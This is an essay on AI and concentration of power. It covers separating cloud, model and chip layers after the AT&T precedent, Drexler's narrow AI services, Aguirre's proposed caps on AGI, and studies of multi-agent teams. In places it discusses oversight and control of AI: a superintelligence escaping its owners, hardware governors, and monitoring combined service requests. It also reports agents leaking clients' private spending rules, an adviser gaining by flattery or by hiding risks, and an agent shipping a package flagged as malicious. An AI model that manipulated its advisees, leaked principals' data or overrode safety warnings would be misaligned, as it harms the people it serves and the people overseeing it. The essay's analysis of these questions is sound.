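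AI's effect on firm size may depend on which abilities it adds. In the theoretical model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a firm's preferred size depends on how well its members coordinate, not on how competent they are. An AI that was very good at individual tasks but poor at working with others would therefore give firms less reason to grow than one that coordinated well.

Retail offers some early evidence. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart connected its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter by 2017. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite studies linking heavy investment in information technology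 to larger firms and more concentrated industries. Big chains had other advantages, such as bargaining power over suppliers, so technology explains only some of the shift in retail.

AI could also move knowledge from headquarters to local businesses. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, notes that a franchise's headquarters has expertise in marketing and supply chains. AI could give that expertise to a restaurant owner, who might then leave the franchise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this possibility, but expect centralisation to prevail where local businesses depend heavily on one another. Centralisation may also impair learning. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model AI aggregators, which combine information from many people, and show that replacing specialised local aggregators with a single global one makes learning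 worse in at least one respect.

Goldfarb's restaurant owner needs affordable access to good AI, which is more likely if several developers compete. If one company supplied the AI to every independent restaurant, it could raise the price until it took most of what the restaurants gained by leaving the franchise.

### The antimonopoly proposal

Narechania and Sitaraman divide the AI industry into four layers, each of which depends on those below it. When they wrote, a person using ChatGPT was using an application that ran on an OpenAI model, on Microsoft's cloud, with chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC made. They suggest different rules for different layers:

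| Layer | What it supplies | Main rules they suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Processors | Equal treatment of customers while chips are scarce |
| Cloud | Rented computing power | Separation from the layers above, public and uniform prices, easier switching |
| Models | Training data, trained models and access to them | Equal access for other developers, and possibly shared training |
| Applications | Products such as chatbots | Protection mainly through the rules for lower layers |

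The central proposed rule is structural separation of the cloud from models and applications. Its precedent is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which, with one exception, barred American railways from carrying goods from companies they had a stake in. Without that ban, a railway that owned a coal mine could have given its own coal better service than a rival's.

A strict separation rule for AI would make Google choose between its cloud business and its Gemini models, and Microsoft between its cloud business and its AI assistants. If the rule covered part-ownership, as the railway rule did, cloud companies would also have to sell their stakes in developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Narechania and Sitaraman see easy enforcement as an advantage of separation, because a regulator would only have to establish which businesses a company is in, without investigating how it treats each customer.

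Separation alone would leave a cloud company free to turn customers away, favour one over another or charge them all too much. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore combine it with non-discrimination rules, under which the company would serve nearly everyone on the same published terms. Regulators might also set its prices.

Interoperability rules would make it easier for customers to switch companies. American phone companies have to connect calls to one another's networks and let customers keep their numbers when they change carriers. Kasy calls social media platforms "artificial natural monopolies" because their owners could connect them in the same way but choose not to. A common programming interface for AI models would let an app developer replace one company's model with another's without rewriting the app.

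Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest requiring competitors to train a shared model while each keeps its own data. This would reduce the leader's data advantage. But many applications would then rely on the same model, so a single flaw or hidden loyalty could affect all of them.

They doubt that open models can replace such rules, since anyone running one at scale still needs chips and a cloud. They cite Amazon, which built its own database service on the open-source database MongoDB and so competed with its creators. They also warn that open models might quickly fall behind those of integrated companies. Raschka's three-month gap suggests that this fear was overstated, but it does not reduce the power of the companies that own the data centres.

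### The breakup of AT&T

The closest precedent for separating the AI industry is the breakup of the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly owned by AT&T. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) reports that Bell had more than 85 percent of local service, 85 percent of long-distance service and 82 percent of the telephone equipment market. Rivals in long distance and equipment could reach customers only through Bell's local lines, much as AI developers depend on cloud providers. In 1974 the Justice Department sued AT&T, alleging that it had refused to connect these rivals.

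William Baxter, who took charge of the case against AT&T in 1981, wanted to separate the parts of the business best suited to regulation from those that competition could control, according to History of Computer Communications. AT&T agreed to settle in January 1982. A federal court approved the settlement as a decree that August, and AT&T gave up its local telephone companies on January 1, 1984.

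The decree, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982), split the local telephone companies from AT&T. It barred them from offering long-distance or information services, making telephone equipment, or entering any other business that was not a regulated natural monopoly. Exceptions included selling equipment they had not made and publishing printed directories such as the Yellow Pages. The local companies had to give every long-distance company access "equal in type, quality, and price" to AT&T's. AT&T kept the long-distance and equipment businesses but could not publish electronic information over its own lines for at least seven years.

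The decree also limited the local companies by territory. It divided the country into exchange areas, and they could carry calls within an area but not between areas.

AT&T grouped its 22 local companies under seven regional ones, each with its own board. Gilroy (1984), in *The American Telephone and Telegraph Company Divestiture*, reports that the Bell System had $150 billion in assets and almost a million employees before the split. The new AT&T expected to have $34.3 billion and 373,000 employees in 1984. The seven companies still needed to share some engineering and emergency planning, so they set up a joint organisation with a budget of $878 million for 1984. This budget roughly measures the coordination that remained necessary, though the Bell System had already been paying for much of this work.

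New equipment makers entered the market quickly. The local companies bought 92 percent of their equipment from Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, in 1982, but only 58 percent in 1986. The number of American companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

Watzinger and Schnitzer measured the effect on innovation by comparing patents in technologies where Bell had been active with patents in similar technologies where it had not. After the breakup, patents in Bell's fields rose by 19 percent relative to the others (plausible range 7 to 31 percent), or about 1,065 a year. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year, a drop of 24 percent, but their number of important patents did not fall. Companies can file more patents without innovating more, but research spending in the industry also rose.

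The breakup's effect on prices is harder to isolate. Long-distance calls became much cheaper in the years that followed, while many households paid more for local service, partly because regulators moved costs from long-distance bills to local ones. New technology was also making calls cheaper to carry.

The local companies soon tried to escape the limits. In 1984 Judge Harold Greene, who oversaw the decree, ruled on thirteen petitions for waivers. According to a later U.S. Department of Justice court document, four of the seven regional companies asked the court in July 1994 to cancel the decree. Congress replaced it with the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which let the local companies offer long-distance service if they opened their networks to competitors.

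The decree had forbidden AT&T to buy back any of the local companies, but it did not stop them from buying each other. Southwestern Bell, renamed SBC, bought two of the other regional companies in the late 1990s. In 2005 it bought AT&T and took its name, and a year later it bought BellSouth. Four of the seven regional companies then had the same owner as AT&T's old long-distance business. Two others became part of Verizon.

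Verizon, cable companies and mobile networks competed with the new AT&T, so the old monopoly did not fully return. The equipment business, which AT&T had spun off as Lucent in 1996, also stayed separate. But the legal separation of local from long-distance service lasted only twelve years.

### Objections to breaking up AI companies

Separation would sacrifice some benefits of integration. If two companies in a supply chain each add a 20 percent markup, the customer pays 44 percent more than the original cost, and a merged firm might charge less. A firm that makes both chips and models can also design them to work well together, as Google does. Watzinger and Schnitzer warn in *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T* (ProMarket, 2023) that breakups can be enormously costly and should happen only if cheaper remedies will not work.

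Narechania and Sitaraman would allow chips and cloud services to stay together if regulators thought that useful. They also argue that a cloud company with no AI products would have to compete by improving its cloud. The patent evidence supports their argument about innovation, but the telephone network already existed in 1984, whereas AI companies are still building their data centres. Cloud companies have also financed many of the leading AI developers. Forcing cloud companies to sell their stakes too quickly could leave those developers short of money and so reduce competition between models.

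It is also hard to say where one layer ends. If a cloud company offers customers a ready-made model for transcribing speech, the model could be seen as part of its computing service or as a rival to its customers' products. Similar questions produced the thirteen waiver petitions. Noam argued in *The AT&T Settlement, Local Operating Companies, and the Contestability of Local Distribution* that the strict containment of the local companies was the settlement's main problem. The decree did allow a company to enter a new market if it showed "no substantial possibility" that it could use its monopoly to impede competition there, but in practice this test gave one judge a great deal of influence over the industry.

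The alternative is to let companies stay integrated and police their behaviour, which can be even harder. Watzinger and Schnitzer note that federal regulators spent decades before the breakup trying to open AT&T's markets with conduct rules. An earlier settlement had also required Bell to license its existing patents to competitors for free. Patenting rose after the breakup, which suggests that separation achieved something these measures had not.

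Some opponents worry that separation would weaken the United States. The Defense Department pressed Baxter to settle the AT&T case, and today's critics argue that breaking up American technology companies would help China. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that concentration is itself a security risk, because the failure of one company or location could disable critical infrastructure. Watzinger and Schnitzer's figures also count only inventors living in the United States, so foreign companies do not explain the increase in patents. Splitting the layers need not make any of them smaller. Google's cloud business, for example, could keep all its data centres after being separated from Gemini. The worry is more convincing if only integrated companies can afford to keep building at the current pace.

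### What limits on companies add

Separating a cloud company from its model business would change who has to agree before someone can use an AI system's capabilities, but would leave those capabilities unchanged. If one company owns both businesses, its chief executive can order them to work together, even if its engineers have carefully divided their data and tasks. After separation, both companies' boards have to agree, and either company can sue if the other breaks their contract.

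The Bell breakup achieved this even though the same shareholders initially owned all eight companies. AT&T had given its shareholders the stock in the local companies, but the local companies' managers no longer answered to AT&T and soon bought equipment from other suppliers.

Separating the layers might also make some routes to a coup harder. An executive who wanted to build secretly loyal AI would have to rent computing power from a company he did not control, whose staff might notice something wrong and refuse to serve him. However, non-discrimination rules make refusal harder, because they oblige cloud companies to serve nearly everyone. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that governments could make cloud companies liable for what customers do with AI, or require users to have licences. Liability would give cloud companies a reason to screen customers, but it would also give back some of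 the discretion that non-discrimination rules take away. Licensing would give officials power over who can use advanced AI.

Separating the layers also does not stop a company from dominating one of them. If user feedback makes AI models a natural monopoly, one independent developer could supply everyone. Regulators could control its prices, but its executives would still decide what the model is trained to do. Kasy thinks the people affected by that decision should make it, perhaps through randomly chosen panels similar to juries. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that users could own and govern some models through cooperatives.

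## Narrow AI services in place of one general system

Another proposal is to build many AI systems that each do one kind of job, instead of one that can do almost anything, and to have people make the decisions that connect the jobs. Splitting up companies, by contrast, changes who owns an AI system but leaves it as capable as before.

In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler made the fullest case for narrow AI services in place of one general system, mainly as a forecast of how AI would develop. In 2025 Anthony Aguirre, who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, proposed that governments require something like it. Both think this approach could provide most of the benefits of advanced AI. Whether it would also spread power depends on who combines the services.

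### Comprehensive AI services

Writers on AI risk had often pictured superintelligence as a single agent that improves itself until it far surpasses people, then pursues some goal. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that this picture is modeled too closely on human minds. Customers want a translated document or a spacecraft design, and an AI system can supply either without having any goal beyond that task.

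His alternative is "comprehensive AI services". Each service performs a task for someone, and the collection is comprehensive because one of the services develops new ones. If no existing service can design heat pumps, the development service produces one that can. Together, the services could then do anything a general system could, even though each one is limited.

Drexler wants each task to have limits in space, time and scope, and he wants developers to charge the system for the resources it uses and the side effects it causes. One way to write such an objective is

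score = V − aR − bE

V is the value of the result within the task's limits, R is the resources used, and E is the effects outside the task. The developers choose a and b, the weights on R and E. Suppose a service arranges the machines in a factory. If another day of computing costs $5,000 and would add only $2,000 to the layout's value, the service scores best by stopping. Getting the town to move a road might save the company $1 million, but V counts only savings inside the factory, so trying to do this would not raise the service's score.

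On this view, making a system better at a bounded task makes it worse at everything else, because spare abilities cost money. Drexler compares such a specialized system to a race car, which cannot carry a busload of passengers. The argument relies on developers anticipating side effects. For example, if they forget to penalize noise, a service that designs factory layouts won't be optimized to keep the factory quiet.

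Developers can also set limits without understanding how a model works inside. A model cannot pass on information that it neither received nor could infer. Its developers can restrict its size, clear its memory between jobs and watch which other services it calls. In Drexler's example, a food-production system that asks for help making neurotoxins should trigger a warning. Drexler allows a system with a narrow task to have broad knowledge. A translation service, for example, may need to know a great deal about the world to translate well.

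A system of narrow services needs a way to send each task to the right service. Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as vectors (lists of numbers), so that a task lies close to the services suited to it. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which for vectors of length one is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A score of 1 is a perfect match. A task at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 with a service at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.6 with a service at (1, 0), so it goes to the first service. Real systems use far longer vectors. If no service is close, the development service has to adapt an old one or build a new one, which takes longer.

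### Building a factory from services

Drexler sketches how engineering design would work under this arrangement, and the sketch extends naturally to a large project. Suppose a company wants to build a factory that makes batteries for buses. The work might divide like this:

| Service | What it receives | What it returns | Where it stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements | Conversations with managers | A precise specification | When managers approve it |
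| Layout | The specification and maps of three sites | Ten designs with costs and risks | After 12 hours of computing |
| Production line | The battery design and output target | A list of machines and a simulation | At a fixed computing budget |
| Purchasing | The approved list of machines | Quotes and draft contracts | Before signing or paying |
| Scheduling | Approved drawings and contractors' dates | A timetable for the week | At the end of the week |
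| Review | Finished designs and safety rules | A list of faults | After each report, when its memory is cleared |

The layout service generates designs, simulates and scores them, and tries again. It can store good designs in a shared library for later projects. Rival services can propose alternatives, and the review service has no stake in any of them. No service's task depends on the factory being built. The layout service completes its task when it returns ten designs, even if the company then cancels the project.

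Developers need to take particular care in how they score services that give advice. Suppose managers have a 30 percent chance of accepting a design worth $10 million and a 90 percent chance of accepting one worth $6 million, so the expected values are $3 million and $5.4 million. If developers reward the adviser for expected value, it does better by recommending the less valuable design, and better still by raising the chance of acceptance through flattery or hiding risks. Drexler would reward it only for a design's value if accepted, so that it gains nothing by manipulating the managers. He concedes that competition may push vendors to reward acceptance as well, since customers may prefer an adviser that tells them what they like to hear.

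### Who holds the plan

In Drexler's version, people control the overall plan for the factory. The board chooses the site and the budget, and a project director approves each stage before the next begins. He expects people to keep these decisions because they would gain little by handing them to AI. Speed matters in missile defence and high-frequency trading, but a board has weeks to choose a site. An AI system that could make an excellent decision could also offer the board several excellent options. Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless someone forces them out.

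Using narrow AI services in place of one general system would keep machines from running the project, but the same few executives would still be in charge, and they would need the cooperation of far fewer employees.

Drexler's complete system includes a service that coordinates the others and presents them to the user as a seamless whole, and somebody also has to run that service. For the battery factory, it would hold the specification, the order of the tasks and the results so far. If the company rents the service, the vendor may be able to read the plan or halt the project, whereas a company that owns it can replace any supplier that objects and carry on.

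Dividing a project into narrow tasks can even make it easier to misuse. The four administrators in the earlier example of the illegal file offered some protection because each knew what the leader was asking for, but most workers on the Manhattan Project did not know they were helping to build a bomb. Suppose the battery factory is really a nerve-gas plant. A general contractor who saw the whole plan would recognise it and refuse nine times in ten, so the owner would succeed one time in ten. If six narrow suppliers each saw only a fragment and had a 5 percent chance of recognising the plant, the chance that all six would carry on is 0.95⁶, or about 74 percent.

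Drexler's idea of monitoring which services a project uses would help here, because an unusual combination of requests can reveal a purpose that no single request does. But the monitoring would be useless if it reported only to the owner. A government inspector with access to the coordinating service's records could stop the nerve-gas plant.

### Aguirre's gates

Drexler thought people would probably build general agents unless someone actively prevented it, but he did not propose a ban. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants governments to prevent people from building them. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the combination of autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A system with all three at or above the level of the most capable people could replace workers outright.

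Many useful systems have only one of three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) to a high degree. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous but neither general nor especially intelligent. A small language model can discuss almost anything, though not expertly. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human but does nothing else. Systems with two of the properties, such as an expert question-answering system that takes no actions, are more useful and need more careful management. Aguirre calls systems with one or two of the properties Tool AI, and he wants governments to "close the gates" to systems that combine all three at high levels.

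Aguirre's chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes that governments cap the total computing that goes into any model's output, including training, at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and the speed at which a model runs at 10²⁰ operations per second. The caps are mainly meant to stop runaway progress to superintelligence. They apply to computing because officials can count it, whereas there is no agreed measure of generality. Aguirre admits that better algorithms could make the caps too loose, or eventually irrelevant.

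For systems that combine the three properties, he relies first on liability. Developers would have to pay for any harm their systems caused, even if the developers had taken reasonable care, and a victim could recover the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. Some executives could face criminal charges. A company could return to ordinary liability, under which it pays only if it was at fault, by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or had sufficient guarantees of safety and control. Licensing would follow, with stricter requirements for more capable systems. The liability rules would give companies a financial reason to build narrow systems before any regulator had written detailed standards.

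Aguirre's later paper *Control Inversion* (2025) explains why he would not trust even a well-intentioned owner with superintelligence. He says meaningful control requires that people can understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. He compares the owner to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's speed, so that a year of the company's work passes in about a week of the executive's time. Even a loyal staff could not explain most of their decisions to the executive before acting on them.

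He concludes that a superintelligent system would absorb power, whereas a tool gives power to the person using it. Whoever built the first superintelligent system would not control it for long. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, took the paper to mean that people could survive the arrival of such systems and still lose their power to them.

If Aguirre is right, the gates would protect everyone, including the owners of AI companies, from AI that takes power for itself. But by the same reasoning, Tool AI would give power to whoever controls the tools.

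### How much capability narrow systems lose

In *Engineering the future*, another chapter of the same essay, Aguirre estimates that without AGI "we may lose surprisingly little". He points out that some of the most capable AI systems are narrow. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, used about one hundred-thousandth as much computing as the language model GPT-4. Biologists and chemists could use tools like this to make discoveries without being replaced by an artificial scientist. He accepts that some cures would arrive later, but thinks waiting is better than risking a catastrophe, since people could still build AGI once they knew how to do it safely.

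Aguirre also mentions driving, a harder case. It looks like a narrow task, and fairly small systems can do it reasonably well. But making a car reliable enough for public roads takes extensive knowledge of the world, because a driver may meet a runaway mattress or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. One compromise would be to spend half of a fixed computing budget on general training and half on making the model excellent at a narrower range of tasks.

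When Drexler published his report in 2019, AI systems were so specialised that he called generality a challenge and found it hard to imagine a single system that could generalise across all of human knowledge. A month later, OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-2. In 2023, Drexler acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, one language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He thought this significantly weakened his argument that packing so many abilities into one system would be needlessly complex, but did not quite defeat it.

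In mathematics and programming, general models have since outperformed some specialized systems. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, both built for mathematics, scored 28 out of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. In 2025 an advanced version of the company's general model, Gemini, read that year's problems in English and scored 35 within the contest's four and a half hours. The scores are not directly comparable because the problems were different, but the general model also needed less help.

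In 2025, OpenAI published a comparison of a specialised model and a later general model on the same problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. The company had tuned the specialised model, o1-ioi, for the contest and written strategies for choosing which answers to submit. It scored 213 points under contest rules. The general model, o3, scored 395 without those strategies, enough for a gold medal. The result shows how quickly a specialised model can fall behind when general models are improving, but it does not isolate the effect of specialisation, because o3 was also a newer and stronger model.

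By 2026 general models such as Claude were doing much of the work that Drexler had assigned to separate services, including writing most of Anthropic's code and finding software flaws for its partners. Predicting protein structures is different because it depends more on biological data than on language. An agent that needs a protein structure can use AlphaFold, much as Drexler imagined a coordinating system using specialized services.

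Drexler's forecast is more accurate as a description of how companies use AI. They give a general model a role through extra training, instructions and tools. He noticed in 2023 that this was easier than he had expected, because a general model's training already covers most of what each role requires. He was less accurate about general agents, which he had thought would offer no compelling advantage. Companies now use them to write software, browse the web and operate other programs for long periods. By 2023 he suspected that such agents would be easier to build than he had once believed, and that somebody would probably build them, but he still knew of no persuasive reason to prefer one powerful agent to an equally capable team of task-focused ones.

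The claim that little capability is lost holds when a company gives a general model a narrow role, but the company still has the general model and can change its role at any time. Training only specialist models would limit the company's own executives as well as its customers, but the company would probably fall behind, at least in mathematics and programming.

Aguirre recognises part of this difficulty. Pushing hard on one of his three properties tends to increase the others, and it may be hard to make a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an autonomous one. He mentions that developers might get around this by training models that plan poorly or that avoid answering questions about what to do.

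### When specialists act as a general system

Even true specialists may not remain narrow once someone connects them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that specialised systems working in coordination can act as a general one. Suppose the battery company stops requiring approval between stages. The layout service now sends its best design straight to purchasing, which signs contracts and passes the delivery dates to scheduling. The company then adds a service that compares the factory's profits with a target and decides what to build next. Each service still does a bounded job, but together they form a system that chooses projects and carries them out.

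Drexler partly anticipated the objection. He argues that a collection of services has a different structure from a single agent. The services can have different information and objectives, and some can be assigned to find fault with others. These arrangements also make it harder for them to deceive people together. Competing suppliers do not become a single agent just because a customer buys from all of them. But he admits that there is "no bright line" between safe services and dangerous agents. Connected services might begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and he calls for more research into when that would happen. In the battery company's case, the managers intended the services to act like one agent, and the structural differences he describes cannot prevent that.

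Aguirre accepts that a combination of tools could be highly general and highly capable, and he recommends building such combinations, with components that communicate in ways people can follow and with people making the important decisions. He wants guarantees, ideally mathematical proofs, about whatever the system does by itself. Developers can already prove simple properties of short programs, for example that a person can shut them down, but proofs about large AI systems are still a goal.

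His limits on computing also address Carlsmith's point more directly than a ban on general models would. The cap on speed applies to a whole system of connected networks and other software, so a company could not escape it by dividing a large model into small ones that work together. Chips could also carry a built-in list of the other chips they may connect to, which would limit how many could be linked. These measures would restrict how much the combined system could do in a given time, but the battery company could still remove every human approval within that limit.

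### Sharing power without giving up control

The people who assemble the services keep the combined power, and neither author argues otherwise. Drexler writes that services are neutral tools that could help bad actors. He considers his model compatible with both centralised and decentralised control of AI. If AI speeds up AI research, a company with better private tools could pull far ahead of its rivals, even if those tools were all narrow. In 2023 he expected the main threat to come from careless, malicious or power-hungry people.

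Drexler distinguishes a large capability from a large advantage. A service that designs weapons brilliantly gives its owner little power over rivals with equally good services, so the danger comes from being the only one to have it. This suggests dividing complementary services among organisations, an option he raises briefly, so that each depends on the others. If independent companies ran the battery factory's purchasing and review services, the executives could not remove those checks with a single order. They could still switch to other suppliers, unless a law required independent review.

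Drexler's plan for dealing with dangerous agents, by contrast, would concentrate power. He imagines security services with far more resources than any potential attacker, continuous surveillance of physical threats, and the means to stop them in advance. He wants these services to be impartial and purely defensive, but whoever directed them would have close to the power of a world government, and no rival could resist. He recognises that this raises deep questions about law and political order, which he leaves open.

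Aguirre expects concentration of power to remain a serious problem after the gates close. A few large companies could own the best tools, or governments could use them to entrench their own rule. The rising cost of frontier systems makes corporate concentration more likely. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) contrasts this trend with the 1970s, when computers were becoming smaller and more widely distributed.

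Releasing models openly would spread the capability, but anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. Aguirre therefore wants strong restrictions on which models developers may release openly. He also doubts that open models would do much to disperse power, because free operating systems have not ended the dominance of Microsoft, Apple and Google. That comparison may be too pessimistic about AI, since the best downloadable models are close behind the best closed ones. This also strengthens his worry about safeguards, because people can remove them from models that are nearly as capable as the best.

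His solution is to centralise control of the risks while spreading the benefits. Public agencies or non-profit organisations could develop some of the models. AI companies could pay the people whose data they train on, and governments could invest AI taxes in a fund that owns shares in the companies and pays dividends to citizens. People could also have AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests ahead of the provider's, which might, for example, help a tenant argue with a landlord's AI. However, most of the other measures distribute money, and a dividend gives citizens no more say over what the models do.

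Controlling the risks would give someone a great deal of power. Aguirre describes chips that run only for a licensed amount of computing, after which the user needs new permission. The chips could also behave differently depending on their location, which would make territorial limits hard to evade. A "governor" with authority over the licences could turn off a model by refusing to renew its licence. The order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026 depended on the company's compliance, whereas a governor could act through the hardware. Aguirre also wants international agreements and independent audits, which would make it harder for one government to misuse the controls. The Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, an interview about his later essays, also includes limits on access, which would require someone to decide who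 qualifies.

The gates also depend on the market concentration that antimonopoly lawyers want to reduce. Aguirre thinks governments could enforce his limits with the cooperation of only a handful of companies, because so few make advanced AI chips. If many independent manufacturers entered the market, AI developers would have more choice of supplier, but governments would have more factories to inspect and would be more likely to miss one that sold unrestricted chips.

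## Dividing work among many AI agents

Drexler proposed replacing one general system with many narrow services. This is attractive only if the divided system still works well and the services stay separate. Since 2025, researchers have tested both conditions on teams of AI agents. How much dividing the work hurts performance varies enormously by task, and agents that can see one another's work are less separate than they appear.

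### Where teams gained and lost

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of agents in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Single agents and teams had the same instructions, tools and total computing budget, so a team could not outperform a single agent just by using more computing power.

The study tested four kinds of team. In "independent" teams, the agents never communicated, and a program joined their answers together. In the second kind, a coordinator handed out the work and checked the results. In the third, the agents debated as equals, and the fourth combined some coordination with some debate. The table shows how often a single agent succeeded and how much the best and worst kinds of team changed that rate.

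| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative, so the best finance teams succeeded 63 percent of the time instead of 35. Across all six tasks, using a team had almost no effect on average (−0.3 percent). The software and command-line results come from only 20 problems per combination, so small differences in them mean little.

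In finance, one agent can read a company's filings while another follows the news and a third studies its operations, and a coordinator can then combine their findings. But making a stone wall in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. The Minecraft teams assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the materials, although the agent doing the crafting could have done both instantly.

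Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. This was the study's most robust statistical result. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier, and today's models probably exceed 45 percent on many more tasks. If the pattern persists, dividing routine work among agents will become less worthwhile as single agents improve.

Some of the loss comes from bad design. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined seven popular frameworks for building agent teams and found failure rates between 41 and 86.7 percent. The 14 kinds of failure they identified involved badly specified jobs, agents working at cross purposes, or poor checking of the result. Two redesigns raised success by 9.4 and 15.6 percent. However, the study had no matched single agents for comparison, so it cannot show how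 many of these failures a single agent would have avoided.

### Channels and handovers

If every agent can talk to every other, n agents have n(n − 1)/2 channels between them. Four agents have 6 channels, eight have 28 and sixteen have 120, so doubling the team roughly quadruples the channels. If sixteen agents report only to a coordinator, they need just 16 channels, but then everything has to wait for the coordinator.

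Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, connect this to research on companies, where growth brings savings from specialisation until the costs of communication and management overtake them. (They describe the channels as multiplying exponentially. The growth is actually quadratic, which is slower, though still faster than the growth of the team.)

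Another problem with step-by-step work is that each agent must pass on everything the next one needs. Suppose each handover has a 5 percent chance of losing something essential. A ten-step job split among ten agents has nine handovers, so the chance that nothing essential is lost is 0.95⁹, or about 63 percent. A single agent that remembers the whole job has no handovers. Agents working in parallel must still report to a coordinator, but a lost report spoils only one part of the job, and the coordinator can ask for it again.

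Kim and colleagues counted the turns (rounds of reasoning and response) that each arrangement used. A single agent averaged about 7, a team with a coordinator 28, and a team that combined a coordinator with direct discussion 44. They fitted this formula to the averages:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

It predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. With a fixed budget, this leaves each agent in a large team little for the task itself. But the best size depends on the work. In the software projects studied in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), each agent used the least text on average in teams of about eight, and coordination dominated in larger teams.

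### Ten thousand agents on one problem

A rich owner doesn't have to keep to a fixed budget. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the agents proved that their solutions can "blow up", producing infinite speeds. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents, which used a model that wasn't available to the public.

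OpenAI divided the problem before the agents started. Some groups worked on versions of the question that would lead to a proof that the equations always behave well, and separate groups tried to show that they don't. The company also set easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of them, on fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours.

The Navier–Stokes solution came 88 hours after the first agents started, according to OpenAI figures quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, took another 17 hours. The agents sent 2.7 million messages about the problem and produced roughly 130 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write.

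The team apparently kept its messages manageable by having agents work alone for long stretches and share results only occasionally. Ten thousand fully connected agents would have almost 50 million channels, and the team sent only about one message for every 18 of them. The agents also produced about 48,000 tokens for each message they sent, ten times what Kim and colleagues allowed on average for an entire trial. Mathematics suits this way of working because an agent can use a proven result without knowing how another agent found it.

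OpenAI executives put the cost of the effort in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the tokens for all the problems OpenAI attempted would have cost $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra model. About $6.5 million of that would have been for Navier–Stokes.

Nobody tested a single agent with the same model and budget, so the result does not prove that the team was better than one agent would have been. OpenAI's model was also significantly more capable than Astra, and a dispute over credit leaves it unclear how much the agents relied on other mathematicians' unpublished work. Even so, dividing the work among thousands of agents clearly didn't prevent an extraordinary result, and OpenAI still controlled all of them. An owner who can pay for the messages between agents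 can split a project among ten thousand of them and give up very little capability or control.

### When the agents have different owners

Dividing ownership of the agents, as well as the work, changes who can step in when something goes wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those in which several organisations share a set of rules. Under shared rules, no organisation can inspect or change all the agents by itself. This makes accidents harder to manage, but it is also the reason to divide ownership if the concern is concentrated power.

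To study what goes wrong in such systems, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues at Salesforce and several universities recorded more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different people or organisations (*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, 2026). Each agent had its own documents, tools and passwords, and could reach the others only by message. No agent could complete the task alone.

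The agents often failed to ask for what they needed. Whether they contacted another agent depended mostly on whether their instructions mentioned what that agent had. One agent working on an antitrust case said an expert's report was "not provided", but it had never contacted the agent that had the report. In contract negotiations, 73 of 175 valid agreements left out terms that would have helped one side without hurting the other. Teams of four also scored lower than teams of two in these negotiations.

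Separation also did not keep information private. Agents buying on someone's behalf routinely told sellers about the buyer's private spending rules. A data silo between two agents therefore works only to the extent that the agents withhold the data, unless something outside them controls what their messages can contain.

The agents were also poor at checking one another. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. In one software release, a security agent flagged a malicious package, but the agent in charge of the release shipped it anyway because the warning was not binding. The study identifies failures but does not measure how often they happen, and some of them would probably happen under a single owner too.

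### Would separated systems collude?

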